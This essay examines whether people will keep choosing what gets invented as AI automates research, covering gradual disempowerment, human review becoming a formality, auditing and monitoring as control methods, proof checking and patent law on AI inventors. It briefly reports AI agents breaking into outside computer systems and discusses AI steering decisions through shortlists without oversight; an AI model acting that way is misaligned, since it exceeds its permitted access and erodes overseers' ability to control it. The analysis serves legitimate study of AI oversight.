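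Better planning can remove some of the delay. Suppose a laboratory has 20 battery designs and one test bench, and each test takes a month. Testing every design would take 20 months. A machine that could reliably rule out 16 designs in advance would cut this to four months, and adding three more benches would cut it to one month. Even a cleverer machine could not shorten that month until somebody found a quicker test.

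The machine also can't reliably rule out designs without information about how their parts interact. Klainerman, making a different point, describes an origin-of-life experiment on making lipids, the fatty molecules that form cell membranes, in which adding one more compound sharply reduced the yield. Reactions that work separately can fail when combined. A chemist who didn't expect this would learn it only by mixing the compounds, as would a machine with the same information.

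Where robots are clumsy or expensive, people will often still do the physical work of experiments, such as mixing chemicals. A technician might wear a headset and follow a machine's instructions about which flask to fill next. Scarcity would raise such technicians' pay, but it wouldn't necessarily give them a say in what to research. A hospital short of nurses may likewise offer them much higher wages without letting them choose which drugs to develop.

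Manual lab work does sometimes lead to ideas. In 1928 Alexander Fleming noticed that mould had killed the bacteria on one of his culture plates, which led to penicillin, and a technician might notice something that the machine was not set up to detect. But with a camera over every plate, a person would be less likely to be needed for this. Even the manual work may not last, since Adam, the robot scientist, was already growing yeast and measuring it in 2009. Restrepo assumes that computers will be able to control machines for any physical work, and treats robots as a combination of computing and energy. If he is right, handling flasks is like any other task, and its price will eventually fall to what a robot costs.

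### Every task or every occupation?

AI researchers give dates decades apart for when people will stop being needed, depending on the question. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed them since 2016. It asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when they will be able to take over every occupation. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the newest results, which AI Impacts collected in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The researchers estimated a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task by 2042, and the same chance that they will be able to take over every occupation by 2098.

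This is odd because an occupation seems to be made up of tasks. If machines can do every task a surgeon does, better and more cheaply, it is hard to see why surgery would take another half-century to automate. Laws and customs that slow adoption should not explain the gap, because both questions in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) are about what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. According to Portfolio, the survey says it is unclear why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording may explain part of it.

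Perhaps "every task" makes people think of separate exercises, while "every occupation" makes them think of a surgeon who has to handle whatever cases arrive. Claims about research are ambiguous in the same way. Someone who hears that AI can do each step of an experiment may expect automated science soon. The same person may think of judgement and responsibility when asked when AI could replace a good scientist, and give a much later date.

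Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts asks some people for the year in which the chance reaches 50% and others for the chance by a given year, which tends to produce later forecasts. The gap between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations shrank from 105 years in the 2022 survey to 69 in 2023 and 56 in the latest. Over the same period, the forecast date for every task moved from 2059 to 2042.

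The sample also has limits. AI Impacts invited people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% responded, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. Staff at frontier companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. All the answers predate the advances of 2025 and 2026. The gap is therefore poor evidence that people will have work until 2098, though it does give us reason to distrust any forecast based on a single wording of the question.

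### Invention for its own sake

People do many things that machines do better. Human chess has done well since Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The world championship is still a match between two people, and Chess.com passed 100 million members in 2022. Organisers ban computer help during play because spectators want to see what people can do.

Chess also suggests that a partnership with machines might be temporary. In 2005 two amateurs using ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters with their own computers. They were very good at deciding which machine to trust and when. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner seldom improves on their moves.

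The evidence from Go is mixed. Lee Sedol, one of the game's greatest players, lost 4–1 to Google DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016. He retired three years later, saying that even if he became the best player, there was an entity that nobody could defeat. But Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professionals and found that the players made better decisions after superhuman programs appeared, and played more moves that nobody had tried before.

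Invention differs from a game in at least two ways. First, the result matters to people who had no part in it. A patient with cancer will not want to wait for a human to find a cure that a machine could find today. Second, players can always start another game of Go, but a problem can be solved for the first time only once, so a mathematician who has spent a career on a problem loses the chance to solve it first when a solution is published. According to Klainerman, the mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin said that OpenAI's October release had "annihilated" his field of research.

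Klainerman thinks this overestimates the importance of being first. When Descartes translated geometry into algebra, he gave new proofs of theorems known since Euclid, and his method transformed mathematics. Klainerman's proof that certain black holes are stable is well over 2,000 pages long, and he says no goal matters more to him than finding a shorter one that shows why the result is true. If a machine proved something new, he would welcome the chance to work out the proof's essential ideas and develop them. A machine might eventually do this better too, but it could not understand the proof for him.

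Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) imagines the extreme case, a world where technology can do everything and nothing goes badly wrong. Besides losing their jobs, people would have little practical reason to exercise if a pill kept them fit, or to study if a machine could give them the knowledge directly. Bostrom thinks such a life could still be very good, with pleasure, beauty, activities worth doing for their own sake, and purposes that people set themselves, as they do in games. He draws on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In such a world, a person could invent a new kind of clock without a machine's help, just as some people walk up a mountain that has a cable car.

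People train for years to run marathons that nobody needs them to run, so it seems too strong to object that a made-up purpose feels hollow because people can drop it whenever it becomes difficult. Bostrom also notes that some purposes would remain real because they involve other people. For example, a friend may want a clock that you designed, even if a machine could design a better one.

A more serious objection is that inventors usually want to help. Someone who spends ten years on a vaccine wants children to survive, and would hardly be consoled to hear that the work was worthwhile in itself. Restrepo thinks work has given people the sense that others would miss them if they stopped, and that AGI would break this connection. Gregory Conti, a colleague of Klainerman's, similarly fears that people will lose their reasons to strive. A project people choose for themselves can provide difficulty,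 skill and pride, but if it produces a vaccine when a better one already exists, nobody will need it.

Bostrom also assumes that everyone can afford such a life. An amateur inventor might keep every role in invention, from choosing the aim to deciding what to do with the result, but would still need an income. In the economy Restrepo describes, most income goes to the owners of computing. He suggests a universal income, or treating computing as a public resource, like land, and sharing out what it earns.

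## Could people still decide what is invented?

Someone has to decide what all that computing works on, whoever owns it. Even if machines conceived every idea and did all the work, people would still lead invention if they chose the aim and decided how to use the result. Plenty of people already lead this way. A health minister, for example, can commission a vaccine without knowing any immunology, and can refuse to license it when it arrives.

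### What a patron needs to know

In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a method of finding a ship's longitude at sea to within half a degree. Few of its members could have suggested a method, but they knew that navigators who misjudged their position wrecked ships, and they could describe a test, which was a voyage to the West Indies. John Harrison, a carpenter turned clockmaker, spent decades on the problem and built a watch that kept good enough time on the voyage.

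The argument that people will keep leading invention generalises from patrons like these. Research has to serve somebody's ends, and being good at finding the means doesn't give anyone authority over the ends. A machine that understood a disease perfectly could describe what a painless treatment and a quick one would each involve, but the preference between them would still be the patients'. On this view, machines could become far cleverer than people without taking over the choice of aims.

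The analogy is weak in one respect. Harrison needed Parliament's money, and a patron can usually withhold payment or hire somebody else. People can't control a machine that needs no wages this way, so its obedience has to come from how they built it or from their control of its chips and electricity. I. J. Good accounted for this with his condition that the machine be docile. Even if the machines obey perfectly, as he assumed, people could still lose their influence over what gets invented.

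### What an instruction leaves open

Parliament's request was unusually exact, but for fifty years nobody settled whether the aim was a watch or a way of making watches. The method had to be practicable as well as accurate, and the commissioners in charge of the reward doubted that one very expensive watch qualified. In 1765 Parliament made half of the reward depend on Harrison explaining how the watch worked, and the other half on proof that others could make copies.

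A machine working on a vaccine, like the one told to cure cancer, would have to settle many such points, and some that look technical affect who gets protection. Four doses might protect 80% of children and a single dose only 60%, but families far from a clinic may never come back for the second dose. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor observe that anyone who has outsourced software development knows how much of the effort goes into specifying what they want. They expect specifying tasks to become a larger part of human work.

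The machine could stop and ask people each time, but they would soon run out of time. A research foundation with ten reviewers who each work 1,500 hours a year could spend 75 hours on each of 200 proposals, but only four and a half minutes on each if machines sent in 200,000. The foundation would presumably have another machine cut the list to ten and let people choose the winner. Picking one proposal from 200,000 by repeatedly halving the list takes between 17 and 18 choices. The machine would make about 14 of them, and the reviewers would make the last three or so.

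How much those last choices matter depends on the shortlist. If the ten proposals tackle different diseases, the reviewers decide which patients get help. They can't make that decision if the machine has shortlisted ten variants of the same heart drug.

Reviewers who can't follow the science would also depend on a machine's summary of each proposal. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar future for governments, in which politicians still make the decisions in name but ask AI what to legislate, how to word it and even what the existing law is. People who try to review the machines' reasoning may need other machines to help them.

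A foundation could test whether its reviewers were really deciding. Airport security services add fake images of weapons to X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. The foundation could similarly slip proposals with known, serious flaws into the shortlist. If the reviewers approved these as readily as the rest, their approval would be very weak evidence that they were deciding.

### Gradual disempowerment

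The foundation's reviewers lose influence without anyone taking it from them. Kulveit's team calls this gradual disempowerment when it happens across a whole society, and argues that it could become permanent.

The argument starts from two ways people keep economies, cultures and states roughly in line with their interests. One is deliberate action, through votes, purchases, strikes and boycotts. The other is being needed. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has good reason to educate them and keep them healthy. States that live on oil revenue depend on their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI could do their citizens' work, all states might come to resemble oil states. Deliberate action would weaken too, because people would have less money to spend and no labour to withhold.

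Kulveit and colleagues concentrate on the economy, culture and the state, and say only that one could make a similar argument about research. Their argument fits invention well. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and the company decided not to renew it. The employees had no right to choose Google's aims, but they had influence because Google needed them. A company whose machines did all the research would not have to listen to its employees.

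Customers would lose influence as well. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and workers receive about 60% of GDP as pay. Companies look for better painkillers largely because people in pain can buy them. If wages shrank to a tiny share of income, as in Restrepo's model, commercial research would increasingly serve whoever had the money. People might be richer than today even though most new technology served purposes that weren't theirs. Kulveit's team calls this relative disempowerment and warns that strong economic growth could hide it.

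A government could tax the owners of computing and give everyone an income. The team thinks this would move the problem rather than solve it, because citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. It also stresses that society could drift away from what people want even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

Like Vinge, Kulveit's team expects competition to make the drift hard to stop, because companies and states that insist on strict human oversight would lose to those that don't. This is plausible for a company choosing its next product, since a machine that predicts sales better will pick more profitable aims. It is less convincing for public research, because no rival takes over a national health agency for being slow or sentimental in choosing which diseases to study. Governments seem most likely to give up choosing in military research, where falling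 behind could mean losing a war.

The paper argues from incentives and does not measure anything that has happened. It suggests measures, including the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the amount AI spends without supervision. The same figures for research budgets would be better evidence about who leads invention than any count of discoveries.

People can also hand over decisions without losing the power to make them. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people who delegate may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. A patient under anaesthetic, for example, has delegated almost everything but can choose a different surgeon next time. The option of replacing the system is probably the easiest to lose, because Kulveit's team expects people to stop investing in skills that machines are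 about to acquire. If nobody under sixty knew how to run a chemistry laboratory, the foundation could replace its machine only with another machine.

### Can control stay with people?

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that people would have to supervise a vastly superior mind, because they think human abilities depend much more on tools than on biology. In their view, anyone with modern technology is already "superintelligent" compared with people before technology. They consider AI another such tool, and they see no useful sense in which it would be more intelligent than people working with its help. Chess is an exception because speed matters so much, but they expect few real tasks to resemble it.

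They agree with Kulveit's team about the foundation's reviewers. If a person has to approve every action, either the approval becomes a formality or a less careful competitor wins. But they regard this as one extreme, with complete delegation to the machine as the other. Engineers have used methods between the two for decades. Auditors can examine a system before use and at intervals afterwards. Monitoring can alert a person when the system behaves unusually, and a circuit breaker can halt it automatically at a set limit. Designers can also give a system access only to what it needs and make its actions reversible.

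These methods would help the foundation a good deal. Its board could rule that no disease gets more than a fifth of the budget and that every grant must benefit people who cannot pay. Auditors would then check 100 randomly chosen grants each year. If 5% of all grants broke the rules, the chance that the sample contained none of them would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. A few people could therefore detect widespread rule-breaking among thousands of decisions without reviewing most of them. But they would have to recognise violations, which is much easier with a spending limit than with a vague aim such as reducing suffering.

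On competition, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that companies have long raced to cut corners on safety, and that regulation has often ended such races by making companies pay for the harm they cause. Their example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads its competitors on safety and has prospered. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and headed for closure, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. The sample is small and Waymo has other advantages, but the case shows that the company that delegates most recklessly does not always win.

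They also give social media as a counterexample, where competition pushed companies towards recommendation algorithms and regulators reacted slowly. They think this was partly because researchers still dispute what harm the algorithms have done, whereas everyone can see a car crash. Invention can cause both kinds of harm. A drug that poisons people resembles a car crash, and regulators have strong reasons to keep a person responsible for approving it. A disease that machines don't work on is more like the social media case, because nobody can point to a drug that was never looked for. Their reply therefore supports human control over how inventions are used better than it supports human control over the aims of invention.

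"AI as Normal Technology" has two other gaps. It leaves out military AI, where competitive pressure on governments is probably strongest. It also relies on a prediction that AI will not meaningfully outdo trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Even if this prediction is right, an AI that writes the shortlist of possible inventions could influence what people choose without having to persuade them.

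In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference talk to AI researchers, Narayanan (2026) compares the coming change to the replacement of rowing boats by powered ships. Engines took over the rowing, and the crew's work became steering and deciding where to go. In AI research, he expects people to build less and spend more time evaluating what machines have built. He calls automated peer review a trap because reviewers help decide which research counts as progress, and machines that reviewed the papers would control the direction of research.

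He is confident because he thinks AI is much weaker where no program can check the answer. That weakness may not last, and he admits that people are not guaranteed to stay in control. He also warns of a "dependence spiral", in which people use AI for tasks they haven't mastered and then lose what little skill they had. Kulveit's team could accept nearly all of this. The two sides mainly disagree about whether people will resist delegating once it benefits them, and neither can settle that by studying the technology.

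People already give Claude very little direction in some of Anthropic's research. In the 26% that Claude leads, it can complete most of a task from start to finish after "a high-level prompt", according to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). The person writing that prompt may choose an important aim, such as investigating a safety problem that everyone else has ignored, or may do little more than ask for a better next model.

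### Results that nobody understands

In a short story for the journal *Nature*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2000) imagined what human scientists might do once they could no longer follow the best research. The superior researchers in the story are "metahumans" rather than machines. Their parents had them genetically altered as embryos, and they share their findings by a direct digital transfer that an ordinary brain cannot receive. Journals for human readers print translations that puzzle even the most brilliant humans. No one has sent the narrator's journal a report of original research in 25 years.

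The human scientists who remain have become interpreters. Some try to decipher metahuman publications, and others take metahuman devices apart to learn the physics behind them. A third group remotely studies a metahuman particle collider under the Gobi Desert, using a metahuman detector that nobody understands. The narrator defends this work as real science, and it does increase human knowledge. But the interpreters don't choose what the metahumans study or decide whether anyone should use the results.

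The patron's case gains support from the narrator, who suggests that people may notice uses that metahumans overlook. One example is a therapy that would let an adult gradually upgrade to a metahuman mind, which metahumans might never think of exploring because they don't need it. People can therefore still have aims of their own when they no longer understand the means. But metahumans don't work for them, so aims that people can't pursue themselves go unfulfilled.

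Formal proof checking would put people in a much better position, because checking a proof can be mechanical even when finding it took great ingenuity. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks the proof. People who trust the kernel and understand the statement being proved can skip the argument, as the physicists did with OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof.

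Programmers can use the same approach to prove that software meets its specification, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that people now do this with AI-written code. The proof covers only what the specification includes. For example, a medical pump proven never to exceed its dose limit can still harm a patient if somebody entered the wrong limit.

Nobody can write a formal statement that a drug is safe, but clinical trials can play a similar role to proof. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s without fully understanding how they work, because they could see that patients felt nothing and usually woke up. A regulator could approve a machine's drug on the same basis. This evidence is weaker than a proof, since a trial detects only the effects its designers measure, among the people who took part, for as long as it lasts. Trials also cost far more per result, so people would again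 need a shortlist to decide which of a machine's many drugs to test.

Checking lets people reject bad answers without understanding the good ones, which is most of what they need to authorise an answer's use. It helps them much less in choosing goals. Narayanan also objects that understanding is part of the purpose of science, so a field that produced only verified answers would have lost something even if every answer was right. He predicts new jobs for people who extract understanding from machine results. These would resemble the jobs in Chiang's story, except that the people doing them could still tell the machines what to study next.

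### What patent law settles

Judges have already had to decide whether a machine can be an inventor. Stephen Thaler, a technologist, built an AI system called DABUS and credited it with two inventions. Jones Day's *Federal Circuit Affirms Patent Inventors Must Be Human, Not AI* (2022) describes them as a drinks container based on fractal geometry and a light beacon that flashes in a new way to attract attention. Thaler applied for patents and named DABUS as the sole inventor.

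The American patent office refused, and in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases, upheld the refusal. The Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which the court took to mean a natural person. Thaler maintained that he had not contributed to the conception of either invention, according to the legal commentary publisher JD Supra. The court did not have to decide whether he was right. If he was, a machine conceived a new container that had no inventor under American patent law.

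The UK Supreme Court reached the same result under British law in December 2023, and also rejected Thaler's claim that owning DABUS entitled him to patents on whatever it devised. It said the outcome might well have been different if he had claimed that he invented the same container himself, using DABUS as a sophisticated tool.

In November 2025 the American patent office replaced its guidance on inventions made with AI. The February 2024 version had used the Pannu factors, a test for joint inventors, to judge whether a person had contributed enough to an AI-assisted invention. The new guidance in the Federal Register (2025) withdraws this approach because the test applies only among several natural persons. The office now treats AI systems as tools "analogous to laboratory equipment" (quoted in Jones Day's *USPTO Revises Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventorship*, 2025). The USPTO's *Revised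 inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* (2025) applies the same legal standard to every invention, with or without AI. Under that standard, a natural person must have formed a definite and complete idea of the claimed invention (JD Supra, *IP Hot Topic*).

These rules determine who may be named as an inventor and therefore who can hold a patent. Every valid American patent will name only human inventors even if machines come to conceive everything, so patent records won't show whether this has happened. The rules also give applicants a reason to exaggerate their own part. Someone who reads and fully understands a machine's design for a container may be tempted to claim the idea as their own, and an examiner will seldom know otherwise.

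A company can still use an invention it cannot patent, publish it or keep it secret. In drug development, where competitors can copy a finished product cheaply, losing a patent might be expensive enough that companies would keep a scientist involved in conceiving the drug. But this would protect people's role in conceiving inventions, which machines are best placed to take over. Patent law gives credit for conceiving a way to get a result, not for choosing the result, so Parliament's prize for a way to find longitude at sea would not have made it an inventor of Harrison's watch.

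### Declining to close the loop

People might also keep leading invention by refusing to build the machines that would take over. The argument that human-led invention will end depends on there being no law or agreement that restrains all the competitors. If there were one, full self-improvement might never happen, even if it were technically possible.

Several of the people best placed to build self-improving AI have called for restraint. In September 2026, after AI agents broke into outside computer systems, Dario Amodei asked all the frontier laboratories to join a voluntary global slowdown. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, and President Trump disagreed with it. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the non-profit Future of Life Institute, objects in particular to fully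 autonomous self-improvement, which he called "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity" in the Associated Press article that Fortune carried.

Slowing AI development is different from refusing to let AI improve itself without people. If every laboratory worked at half speed, machines would take over the same roles, only later. A rule that people must choose each new model's aims and approve its use could keep people in charge at any speed, and researchers could still use AI in their work.

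In November, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which led critics to call the company's position contradictory. Competition would produce this kind of contradiction, since a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down but refuse to do so alone. Amodei's call is therefore good evidence that some leaders dislike the race, but much weaker evidence that they can stop it.

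How much human review slows AI development also depends on how long each round of self-improvement takes. If a round takes 13 weeks and people need two more to review the new model and set the next aim, the review makes the round about 15% longer. If a round shrinks to one week, the same review makes it three times as long. An agreement to keep people involved would therefore slow development least while rounds are still long, when the danger is also least obvious. It would also be hard to enforce. Inspectors can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use, but they can't tell from a signature on a form whether a person or a machine made the decision.

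*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This leaves out the possibility that people interrupt it. Keeping the loop in AI research open, however, would not be enough to preserve human-led invention everywhere. Human-led laboratories could still build machines that surpass people in chemistry or medicine, and people in each field would then have to decide how much to delegate.

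Parents in Chiang's story refuse the gene therapy that creates metahumans without needing a treaty. A treated child either grows up incomprehensible to its parents or, if they prevent this, has no contact with metahuman culture, so almost no parents choose the therapy any more. But by then there are enough metahumans to carry on the research.
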